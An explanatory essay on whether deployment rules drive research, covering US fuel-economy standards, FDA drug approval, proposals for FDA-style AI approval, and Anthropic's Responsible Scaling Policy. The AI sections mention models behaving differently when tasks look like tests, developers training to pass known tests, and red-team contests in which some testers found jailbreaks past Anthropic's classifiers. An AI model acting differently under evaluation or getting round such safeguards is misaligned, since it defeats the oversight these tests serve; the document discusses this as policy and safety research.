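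The standard applies to the average fuel economy of all the cars a company sells in a model year, so an individual car can fall short of it. The average is a harmonic mean, which is the total distance divided by the total fuel used when every car drives the same distance. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of cars that get 20 and 40 miles per gallon. If one of each drives 100 miles, they burn 5 and 2.5 gallons, or 7.5 gallons over 200 miles. The company's average is therefore 26.7 miles per gallon, below the simple average of 30.

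Klier and Linn (2014), in *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption*, describe three responses that economists have studied. A carmaker can charge more for its less efficient models and less for its more efficient ones, which changes what people buy and raises the company's average fuel economy without any engineering. It can also install fuel-saving technology, or sacrifice some horsepower for better mileage.

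A company that beat the standard earned credits, which it could use in other years and, under later rules, sell to competitors. A company that missed it paid a fine. For many years the fine was $5.50 per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon, so a company that fell 2 miles per gallon short owed $110 on each car.

A fine is a weaker condition than a ban on sale. A carmaker facing a ban could justify spending up to the whole value of its sales on compliance, but one facing a fine has no financial reason to spend more than the fine. Several companies, including Mercedes, chose to pay the fines. The pressure to comply increased in 2011, when the EPA began to regulate greenhouse-gas emissions from cars jointly with NHTSA. Fines under the Clean Air Act were orders of magnitude higher, and Klier and Linn expected every firm to comply from then on.

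Light trucks, which include pickups, vans and most sport utility vehicles (SUVs), have their own, looser standard. In later standards for both classes, NHTSA sets a target for each vehicle based on its footprint, roughly the area between its four wheels, and vehicles with larger footprints get easier targets. A company that sells only small cars therefore has to improve them, whereas under a single average it could pass without doing so. But a carmaker can also make its target easier by building a bigger car. European limits depend on weight in a similar way.

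### Where the progress went

How much better did American cars become, and what did carmakers do with the improvement? Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, answered this with data on nearly every model sold in the United States from 1980 to 2006. He had about 14,400 observations of cars and 12,600 of light trucks, each recording one version of a model in one year. He estimated an equation of this form:

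ln(miles per gallon) = T + b₁ ln(weight) + b₂ ln(horsepower) + b₃ ln(torque) + other features

T, which varies by year, measures how much further a vehicle goes on a gallon than a 1980 vehicle with the same weight, horsepower and torque (the turning force that matters for towing). The b terms measure the trade-offs between fuel economy and these three characteristics. For cars, a 10% cut in weight is associated with about 4.2% more miles per gallon, and a 10% cut in horsepower with about 2.6% more.

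Fuel economy rose by 15% from 1980 to 2006, but it could have risen by nearly 60%, for both cars and light trucks, if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels.

The average car model on offer in 2006 had more than twice the horsepower of the average 1980 model and weighed about 14% more. Multiplying these changes by Knittel's trade-offs suggests that, roughly, two fifths of the progress in cars went into horsepower, a tenth into weight and a third into better mileage. Torque and smaller changes, such as the disappearance of most diesel models, account for the rest.

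T is an imperfect measure of progress because it would also rise if carmakers put more expensive equipment into each car without learning anything new. Knittel checked for this by adding several proxies for spending on technology and concluded that the bias was probably small. T also covers only technology in cars that went on sale, so it measures research indirectly.

The years after 1990, when the car standard did not change, are the most useful for the argument about deployment conditions. Knittel's estimates imply that cars of a given weight and power still became about 1.5% more efficient each year between 1990 and 2006. Carmakers were still adding valves, gears and better fuel systems, but they already met the standard. Petrol had also become about 30% cheaper in real terms between 1980 and 2004, and most buyers preferred extra power to fuel savings. The fixed standard kept carmakers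 from falling below it, but gave them no reason to use new knowledge to save more fuel.

Progress had been much faster in the early 1980s, at about 3.5% a year for cars, when the standard was rising and petrol was expensive. Knittel compared annual progress with both the standard and petrol prices, and found that each was positively associated with progress in cars. The link with petrol prices was more reliable, and changes in the light-truck standard had no detectable link with progress in trucks. He warned against pushing the results too far because he had only 26 annual observations. Klier and Linn add that he did not control for competition from imports. Some of the gains could also happen only once, because front-wheel drive and four-speed automatic gearboxes became common in the early 1980s and few cars were left to convert after that.

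Knittel also calculated what carmakers would have to do to meet the 2007 law, which called for an average of 35 miles per gallon by 2020. If technology kept improving at its usual pace and the mix of cars and trucks stayed the same, they could comply by reversing less than a quarter of the growth in weight and power since 1980. The law was therefore not technology forcing in the sense used for the exhaust limits, because carmakers could meet it without innovating any faster, by directing more of their usual progress to fuel economy.

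### What changed when the standards tightened

NHTSA raised the standard for light trucks in 2003 and the standards for both cars and light trucks between 2007 and 2009. Over the same two years, the European Union replaced a voluntary limit on carbon dioxide, which carmakers had missed, with a mandatory one. Klier and Linn used these changes to test whether a stricter standard changes the rate of progress, its direction, or both.

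They began by estimating the lowest fuel use possible for each model at a given weight and power. Between redesigns, a carmaker can change direction by moving along this frontier, for example by retuning an engine to save fuel and reduce horsepower. To move the frontier itself, it has to install better technology, usually when it redesigns the engine every seven to ten years. The rate is higher when the frontier moves faster.

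The averages for the American market changed soon after the rules did. The frontier for light trucks moved about twice as fast after 2003 as it had in the three years before, and the frontier for cars moved about twice as fast after 2007. Until 2007, the average fuel use of new cars hardly changed because carmakers put the gains into other features, mostly horsepower. After 2007, fuel use fell about as fast as the frontier moved.

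However, petrol prices began rising in 2003 and a recession followed, so the averages alone are weak evidence of the standards' effect. To separate the causes, Klier and Linn compared companies. A new standard requires bigger changes from a company whose vehicles are far from meeting it than from one that nearly complies. If the standard matters, the first company should change more after the rule is adopted, even though both face the same petrol price. Klier and Linn looked for changes from the date of adoption because carmakers redesigning an engine plan for rules that will apply years later.

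The table gives their estimates for a company whose gap to the new standard was one standard deviation larger than average.

| Market | Extra fuel or emissions saved by giving up power or weight | Extra progress per year | Average progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US light trucks | about 5% (2007–09) | 1.5 points (2007–09) | 1.5% |
| US cars | no clear effect | 0.5 points (2010–12) | 1.4% |
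| European cars | about 2% | 0.3 points (2008–10) | 2% |

For light trucks, a company under much more pressure than average improved its technology about twice as fast and gave up torque to gain roughly another mile per gallon. The effects were smaller elsewhere. For American cars, some of the faster progress after 2007 seems to have come from petrol prices, the recession or other influences.

The timing supports the claim that the truck standard itself had an effect. Companies under more pressure began to improve their trucks faster after 2003, but did not do the same with their cars until the car standard tightened. Controlling for petrol prices did not alter the main results. The data end too soon after the change to show whether the standards produced a single jump in technology or a lasting increase in the pace of improvement.

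Buyers gave up horsepower for the fuel they saved. Klier and Linn simulated a 10% cut in fuel use over five years and valued the lost horsepower at the low end of earlier estimates of what people will pay for it. For light trucks, the lost power was worth about as much to buyers as the fuel saved. For cars, the loss was smaller but still considerable. Both losses were smaller when the simulation included the faster technological progress that the standards seem to have caused, because carmakers then had to give up less power to meet the standards.

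Both changes concern adoption, meaning which technology carmakers put into their vehicles. A company can speed up adoption by fitting equipment invented long ago, which Ashford and colleagues would call diffusion. Evidence that the CAFE standards led to new inventions is weaker. Crabb and Johnson counted American patents on energy-saving car technology and concluded in 2010 that fuel prices, not the standards, had driven them. Patents on exhaust devices had shown the opposite pattern. Customers will pay for an efficient engine when fuel is expensive, so carmakers have a reason to research efficiency without a rule. The standards seem to have had more influence on how carmakers used the results.

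### What a fuel price does instead

The best evidence on prices comes from patents in many countries. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) followed 3,412 firms and inventors from 1986 to 2005. They separated "clean" patents, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, from "dirty" ones, on the internal combustion engine. To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, leaving about 6,400 clean and 18,700 dirty patents.

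Fuel prices differ between countries largely because taxes do, and a change in American fuel tax matters more to a company that sells mostly in America. The researchers therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each patent holder, weighting national prices by where the holder had patented before 1986, as a sign of where it expected to sell. This let them compare firms that faced different price changes in the same year, so a worldwide shift such as growing concern about the climate would not by itself produce the result.

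A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. The dirty group included what the researchers call grey patents, which cover ways to make petrol and diesel engines more efficient. These are the closest to the technology measured by Knittel and by Klier and Linn. When grey patents are counted separately, a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 3% more of them and about 8% fewer of the remaining dirty patents. Economic theory gives no clear prediction for grey patents. Expensive fuel makes an efficient engine more valuable, but it also reduces sales of cars that burn fuel, and with them the return on improving their engines.

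Firms with more clean patents also went on to file more clean patents, and firms with a history of dirty patents were especially likely to continue filing dirty ones. A price rise that shifts some research toward clean technology today may therefore have a larger effect later, as the new knowledge accumulates.

Aghion and colleagues also found that an index of government emission rules had no significant effect on either clean or dirty patents. That index covers limits on exhaust pollutants, so their study does not test fuel-economy standards. The effects of prices and CAFE standards can be compared only across studies that used different data and measured different things.

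Like a pollution tax, a fuel price rewards every gallon saved, while a standard stops rewarding a carmaker once it complies, unless the carmaker can use or sell credits for exceeding the standard. A high fuel price also gives people a reason to drive less and affects cars already on the road. A standard makes driving cheaper per mile, so owners may drive more and use up part of the fuel saving. Fuel prices affect technology through what buyers will pay to save fuel and through which models they buy. *The Effects of Market Size and Fuel Costs on Fuel-Saving Technology Adoption*, a study of American cars from 1997 to 2013, estimated that 10% higher sales raise a vehicle's efficiency by 0.3%, because better technology is more profitable on a popular model.

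One clear advantage of a standard is that the government can keep or tighten it when oil becomes cheap and buyers lose interest in saving fuel. But the United States did not tighten its car standard in the 1990s.

### Cars that became light trucks

The shift from cars to light trucks offset some of the fuel saving. From 1980 to 2004, average mileage rose by about 20% for new cars and about 16% for new light trucks, but by less than 6.5% for all new vehicles together. Light trucks, which had lower mileage than cars, grew from about a fifth of sales to more than half. The average standard across all new vehicles changed little after 1983, although neither class's standard fell permanently.

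The legal definition made this easier. According to the National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026), a vehicle can qualify as a "non-passenger automobile", the legal term for a light truck, if it is designed to carry more than ten people, if its main purpose is something other than carrying people, or if it can drive off-road. A family vehicle with four-wheel drive and the right ground clearance can qualify as an off-road vehicle even if its owner only drives it on roads.

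A carmaker struggling to meet the car standard might spend less by redesigning a model to fit the truck definition than by making its engine more efficient. It could then sell the same customers a more powerful vehicle that had to meet a lower fuel-economy target. In the period Knittel studied, the standards did not apply to vehicles with a gross weight above 8,500 pounds, including passengers and cargo.

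It is unclear how much of the growth in trucks the rules caused. Petrol was cheap and many buyers liked SUVs, so the class would probably have grown under a uniform standard too. But Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules* reports that NHTSA said the old system had encouraged manufacturers to change the design of some vehicles so that they would count as light trucks. The agency will narrow the definition from model year 2030, and it expects a substantial share of today's light trucks to be legally reclassified as cars.

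### The standards in late 2026

The narrower definition is part of a much larger retreat. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) on 25 September 2026, with effect from 30 November. It rewrites the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. In the rule, NHTSA argues that earlier standards led manufacturers to make designs that matched neither market demand nor the needs of American families. Critics of the standards therefore also believe that the standards changed what carmakers built.

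The National Law Review gives NHTSA's estimates of the averages required in 2031:

| Class | Earlier standard (miles per gallon) | New standard (miles per gallon) |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 65.8 | 40.2 |
| Light trucks | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| All vehicles | 49.3 | 34.9 |

The fleet averaged 30.1 miles per gallon in model year 2024. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) gives the earlier goal as 50.4 miles per gallon, the figure the Biden administration used. The light-truck figure fell partly because the new definition moves many vehicles into the car class.

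NHTSA based the new limits on what petrol and diesel vehicles can achieve, including hybrids that don't plug in, and left electric cars out of the calculation. In practice, the earlier standards had required carmakers to sell electric vehicles to balance their least efficient models or else pay a fine. The standards remain law, but by the time NHTSA finished the new rule, there was no fine for missing them. Congress had set it to zero in July 2025, according to *It's Official* (2026) from the car news site AutoSpies.

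The rule also stops companies from trading credits earned from model year 2028 onwards with each other. Carmakers had a reason to exceed their targets because they could sell surplus credits to competitors that fell short. Makers of electric cars profited most from these sales. The removal of the fine had already weakened the market, because few companies will buy credits when there is no fine to avoid.

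NHTSA's new, easier limits apply retroactively from model year 2022, whose cars had been on the road for years when the standard changed. This rewards the firms that had done least to comply, because their competitors had already spent money redesigning engines or buying credits to meet the earlier limits. An engine stays in production for most of a decade, so if carmakers expect such reversals when they plan one, they have less reason to design it for the standard in force.

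The main industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, welcomed the rule and has since supported it in court, arguing that carmakers need certainty and stability. California and a coalition of other states, counties and cities have sued to overturn it, as have environmental and consumer groups. The Department of Transportation estimates that the rule will cut the price of an average new vehicle by about $1,290 but add more than $1,600 to its lifetime fuel costs. Sue Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, told NPR that the industry will get less practice at making the cars that other countries want. Petrol cost close to $4.50 a gallon when the government announced the rule, so American carmakers still have some reason to use their engineering to save fuel.

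## Drug approval and who pays for proof of safety

A drug company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe, which Congress has required since 1938, and that it works, which Congress has required since 1962. The company can't pay a fine and sell the drug anyway, as a carmaker could when it missed its fuel-economy standard. This is probably the strictest deployment gate with a long record, and companies have spent enormous sums on research to get through it. Most of that money goes to finding out whether a drug is safe rather than making it safer.

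### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Before 1938 a company could sell a drug without testing it. In 1937 a Tennessee firm made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early treatment for bacterial infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's history *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, the company released 240 gallons without any toxicity tests. The FDA says the drug killed 107 people, many of them children. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938.

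The Act required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the FDA at most 180 days to object. If the agency did nothing, the drug could go on sale. In 1962 Congress removed the deadline, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The 1962 amendments also required proof that a drug does what its maker claims and allowed the FDA to stop or change human trials.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) traces the efficacy rule to hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959. A former medical director of a drug company testified that firms marketed many of their failures. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. That scandal was about safety, but the resulting law's main novelty was a test of efficacy. The FDA had already kept thalidomide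 off the American market under the 1938 law, although some doctors had received it for experimental use.

### How a company proves its case

After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks the FDA for permission to try the drug on people. Trials usually run in three phases:

- In phase 1, researchers give the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and the first side effects.
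- In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives the first real evidence of whether it works.
- In phase 3, several hundred to several thousand patients take part, and researchers usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

The large trials normally assign patients at random to the drug or the alternative, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing trials. It weighs benefits against harms for a stated use, so it may approve a toxic drug for a deadly cancer and reject a less toxic one for headaches.

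Trials also provide an upper limit on how common an unobserved side effect is likely to be. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000 (statisticians divide three by the number of patients to get this 95% limit). Rarer harms may appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug.

A company that wants to sell a new drug carries the burden of proof throughout, so doubt about the drug counts against the company, unlike in the 1973 case over exhaust limits, where doubt helped the carmakers.

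### What the companies bought

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the AI Now Institute (2024) on its study of the FDA, argues that regulation produces evidence about drugs. In her account, people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

The evidence needed for approval is expensive. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial supporting an approval in 2015 or 2016 cost $19 million, though the largest cost hundreds of millions. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in the medical journal JAMA in 2020 that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was around $1 billion, including the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. In 1976 the usual estimate was $24 million, which was 10 to 20 times the figure for the early 1960s.

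Companies pay for much of this research. Stephan Ehrhardt and colleagues found that industry funded about 6,550, or about 36%, of the trials registered in the main American trial registry in 2014. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, funded about 1,050, and universities, hospitals and other bodies funded most of the rest. Industry's share of the total cost was probably higher than 36%, because companies run many of the large phase 3 trials.

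The requirement also supported a new business, the contract research organisation, which recruits patients, runs trials and analyses the data for a fee. Dennis Gillings, a statistics professor in North Carolina, founded one of the largest, Quintiles, in 1982. Thomas Bodenheimer reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2000 that academic medical centres received 80% of industry's trial money in 1991 but only 40% in 1998, as companies moved work to commercial contractors.

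The companies did not invent the basic method. Britain's Medical Research Council published its randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948. The trial was publicly funded, and no approval rule required it. In 1970 the FDA spelled out what it would accept as a well-controlled study, and companies then had to use such methods routinely. Much of this was what Ashford and colleagues call diffusion, the spread of a known technique, though on a scale that public funders had never attempted.

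A later change in the rules shows how much the timing of revenue matters. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises to confirm the benefit afterwards. According to the health department's inspector general, by 2022 companies had not completed confirmatory trials for 104 of the 278 such approvals, and 35 of the 104 had a trial past its planned completion date. Some trials were late for good reasons, such as trouble finding patients. But a company that already sells the drug has less to gain from finishing the trial, and Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval.

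### Proving safety and improving it

A phase 3 trial tests a drug without changing it. If the drug turns out to be dangerous, the company usually abandons it. This makes the drugs on sale safer on average, even if nobody has learned how to make a better one.

In the first section's small model, research raises the chance of passing. A trial mostly reveals whether the drug deserves to pass. Suppose approval is worth $1,000m, the trial costs $100m, and the company thinks the drug has a probability p of succeeding. It should run the trial if 1,000p is more than 100, which means p is above 10%. The trial does not change p, but the prospect of it gives the company a reason to raise p beforehand, since each extra percentage point is worth $10m.

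Companies do some research of this second kind. In the 1990s several drugs, including the hay fever treatment terfenadine, left the market because they could cause dangerous heart rhythms. These drugs interfered with a potassium channel in heart cells. Companies now test drug candidates for this effect early, and chemists try to alter the molecules that cause it. A failed safety test can therefore lead to a safer design, but only where scientists understand the cause well enough to act on it.

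### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The requirement also deterred companies from developing drugs. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active ingredient never marketed before, and other new products, mostly combinations of existing ingredients.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
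| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

The average for new chemical entities fell from 41.5 a year before the law to 16.1 after it. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

new drugs = a + b(prescriptions) + c(spending on doctors) − k(drugs already developed)

Prescriptions and spending on doctors, both in logarithms and averaged over three years, represent the size of the market that companies expected. The last term reflects Peltzman's assumption that companies want a certain stock of drugs and develop new ones to close the gap between that stock and the one they have. He estimated k at 0.67, so companies closed about two thirds of the gap each year. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

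He then asked whether the lost drugs would have been worth having. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before 1962, they would have found out by experience, and demand for those drugs would have weakened compared with demand for drugs introduced later. He used such changes in demand to estimate the money saved on bad drugs and the benefit lost on good ones. The lost benefit was much larger than the savings, and he put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

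### The replies to Peltzman

The number of new chemical entities began falling before the law, from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman responds that his equation accounts for nearly all of this early fall and predicts a recovery afterwards. But the equation has four estimated parameters and only 15 annual observations, which is little data to support those claims. The later average of 16 is about 40% below the pre-law low of 27 and about 60% below his prediction.

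His comparison with Britain is more convincing because it does not depend on the equation. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so its output fell by more than half relative to Britain's. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1964 but did not yet require proof of efficacy. But British companies also got fewer new drugs for their research money as the decade went on, which suggests that something besides American law was making discovery harder.

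Another reply is that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. After 1962 the FDA had expert panels review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of about 3,440 products, roughly 30%, ineffective. If the same share of Peltzman's predicted 41 drugs a year had been ineffective, that would account for about 12 of the 25 missing ones. This estimate is probably too high, because the review included many combination products, which his count of new chemical entities leaves out.

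Peltzman found no sign that the law had removed mainly the weak drugs. If it had, the new drugs that were still approved should have sold better, but each important new drug accounted for about 0.1% of prescriptions both before and after 1962. This reasoning assumes that better drugs sell more, however, and Kefauver's witnesses had complained that promotion could sell a drug that barely worked.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials had already begun to weigh efficacy in the 1950s under the safety law. If so, the years Peltzman used as his unregulated baseline were partly regulated. Carpenter also stresses that doctors and patients trust new drugs because a demanding agency has examined them. Ariel Katz, a law professor, develops this point in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007) using the economist George Akerlof's account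 of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot recognise a bad car will not pay full price for a good one. If doctors could not tell an excellent drug from a fake, its maker could not get full price either and would have less reason to do the research.

Peltzman had considered this possibility in a footnote. He wrote that nobody could easily sell independent drug evaluations, because people who had not paid would use them too, so a public evaluator might raise demand enough to increase the number of new drugs. The number fell during the law's first eight years, so any such effect was too small to offset the cost of the law in that period. The effect could still have grown later, as doctors came to rely on trial evidence.

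The 1962 law almost certainly reduced the number of new drugs, probably by a good deal, but the evidence does not establish by how much or whether patients lost overall. Peltzman's article leaves out safety, so his tax equivalent excludes the value of avoided injuries. The harm from waiting also varies with the disease. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study in the same tradition, found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020.

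### The proposal to treat AI like drugs

Several prominent AI researchers want a similar rule for advanced AI, and some expect it to change what companies study. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before release, as drug companies do. He said such rules would "ensure that developers carry out further research on making AI systems predictable and controllable". He suggested starting with proof that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people.

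The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, made the claim about research even more strongly in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Once such a law is in place, Tegmark said in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, "it's going to spur just massive innovation in the companies". He estimated that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials and safety. (He also said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies, which is wrong, since the drug never reached the American market.)

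The budget comparison is weaker than it seems. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* roughly estimates that 50–90% of drug development spending goes on quality and safety, but that share includes good manufacturing practice, animal experiments and clinical trials. Much of a clinical trial tests whether the drug works, which an AI company would count as ordinary product testing. The figures support the claim that an approval requirement makes companies pay for proof, but they are weak evidence of how much an AI company would spend on making its models more controllable.

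The comparison had reached the White House by May 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that officials were considering a process to release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Opponents replied with a version of Peltzman's argument. Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* warned that approval would hold back useful AI as it had held back promising medicines. According to a commentary in Just Security, the order that followed in June effectively ruled out mandatory approval. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was still calling for an FDA-style process that autumn. In Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he describes drug approval as "about $1 billion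 worth of work" and says it is the least that society should have for AI.

### A molecule and a general model

A drug company tests one molecule, at a stated dose, for a stated disease, but people use a general AI model to write code, give medical advice, run other software and do things its developer never considered. Ball's main objection in the debate is that a regulator needs specific statements to check, such as statements about the chemistry of a turbine blade, and nobody knows which statements would establish that a general model is safe. He also expects that a regulator with broad enough powers would face pressure to block models for other reasons, such as the threat to jobs.

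Tegmark answers that the law would only have to list unacceptable harms and require stricter proof for more powerful systems. The company would then have to show that the risk is low enough. He points out that a trial can reveal a harm that nobody predicted or understood. This is a strength of the drug model, because developers cannot yet explain most of what happens inside a large AI model.

But the calculation from 3,000 patients works only because those patients resemble the people who will take the drug. No comparable sample exists of everything users might ask a model, and some users will look for requests that defeat its safeguards. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so a thousand harmless answers are weaker evidence of safety than a thousand patients who took a drug and stayed healthy. A drug trial also confines most of the danger to volunteers, while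 a model that can act on the internet might harm outsiders during testing.

Efficacy also has no obvious counterpart in AI. In a separate list of lessons from the FDA, the AI Now Institute (2024) notes that people do not agree on what it would mean for AI. Customers can often judge for themselves whether a model is useful, so the efficacy half of the drug rule may matter less.

The length of the approval process is a bigger problem. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay by opponents of the idea, contrasts the 10–15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10–15 months that many AI models stay current. A drug company can also recover the cost of its trials because patents keep out copies for years. An AI developer has no such protection from a rival's next model, so a long approval process would eliminate much of the revenue that is supposed to pay for the research.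 Developers also retrain models and connect them to new tools after release, and a regulator would have to decide which changes require new proof of safety.

The ease of changing a model could also help the gate improve safety. A chemist can rarely repair a molecule that fails in phase 3, but a developer can retrain a model that fails a safety test, add a filter and test it again within weeks. A larger share of the money might therefore go into making the product safer than in the drug industry. But the developer might train the model to pass that particular test, so the regulator would need tests that the developer has not seen.

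## Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic voluntarily adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safety conditions for training and releasing new models. In the announcement, Anthropic accepted that it might have to stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. It argued that this would give it a reason to solve the safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling". If other developers adopted similar rules, it hoped for a "race to the top", in which competition would push them all to solve safety problems.

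Anthropic withdrew the promise to stop in February 2026, about two and a half years after making it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, published a long account of which conditions had produced safety work and which had not.

### Levels, thresholds and the promise to pause

The policy was built on if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) defined the levels roughly as follows in the first version of the policy.

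| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful (Claude 2, the model on sale in 2023) | Refusal training, usage rules, protection against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows some ability to act on its own | Security that criminal hackers are unlikely to defeat, and release only after experts fail to extract dangerous help |
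| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | To be written before training an ASL-3 model |

A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

A model could cross the capability threshold for ASL-3 in two ways. It could make deliberate mass harm substantially easier than search engines and textbooks do, or it could complete half of a list of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not keep it below the threshold, because anyone who stole the model could cheaply undo that training. Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months and whenever effective compute (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning somewhat before the real danger point.

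Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to meet two conditions. It had to secure the model against theft before training it further. Before anyone used the model, experts also had to spend many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously useful help from it. This second condition was a performance standard, and it applied to internal as well as external use, whereas a condition on release alone would not cover internal use.

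Anthropic would have to delay training or release if the safeguards were late. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause. It expected ASL-3 to take intense research and engineering, and thought ASL-4 might require methods that did not yet exist, such as examining a model's internal workings to show that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause that widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces its wording. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.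 Anthropic would decide for itself whether this condition was met, and if it lowered its safeguards, it would have to press the American government for regulation.

### Classifiers for chemical and biological weapons

The policy's clearest product is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters. They are models that separate harmless text from text that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The filters defend against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, each of which works on nearly every forbidden question, because making a weapon would require many answers.

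Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed (such as a recipe for mustard) and what is not (such as a recipe for mustard gas). A language model then wrote many sample requests and answers for each category. The researchers varied the samples by translating them, rewriting them in other styles and imitating known kinds of attack. They trained the classifiers on these samples and a large pool of harmless requests, which were included to reduce false alarms.

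One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model produces it, and can stop it partway through. These filters are the second of four layers in an October 2024 plan on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The first layer is access controls, which let vetted customers such as safety testers work with looser filters. The third is slower, more thorough checks on past conversations, and the fourth is a procedure for responding quickly to newly discovered jailbreaks.

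In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the model blocked 14% without classifiers and more than 95% with them. In a contest with cash prizes, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so this result does not directly apply to the version that customers could use. When Anthropic put an improved version online for a week in February 2025, four participants got past it on every test question, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

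*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) described the next generation, which uses a classifier that judges the request and the answer together. To save computing power, a much lighter check examines the main model's internal activity in every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to that classifier. Testers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

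| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| False refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Attacks by human testers | over 3,000 hours, on the earlier prototype | over 1,700 hours |

The 0.38-point increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two tests with human attackers used different systems and rules, so comparing them doesn't show how much security improved. The fall in computing cost is easier to interpret. Anthropic pays for this computing on every conversation the filter protects, so it had a reason to continue the research after it had met its own standard. Even under a pass/fail test, a firm can therefore gain by finding cheaper ways to pass.

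Like the catalytic converter, the classifiers do almost nothing for the ordinary customer. They cost money and sometimes block a biologist's legitimate question. Work on them is also largely separable from work on making the main model more capable, so they are an easy case for the argument about gates. An official with a safety budget could have recognised that work as safety research and paid for it directly.

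### Did the policy cause the research?

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have reached its level of jailbreak resistance without "something very much like" the policy. He writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

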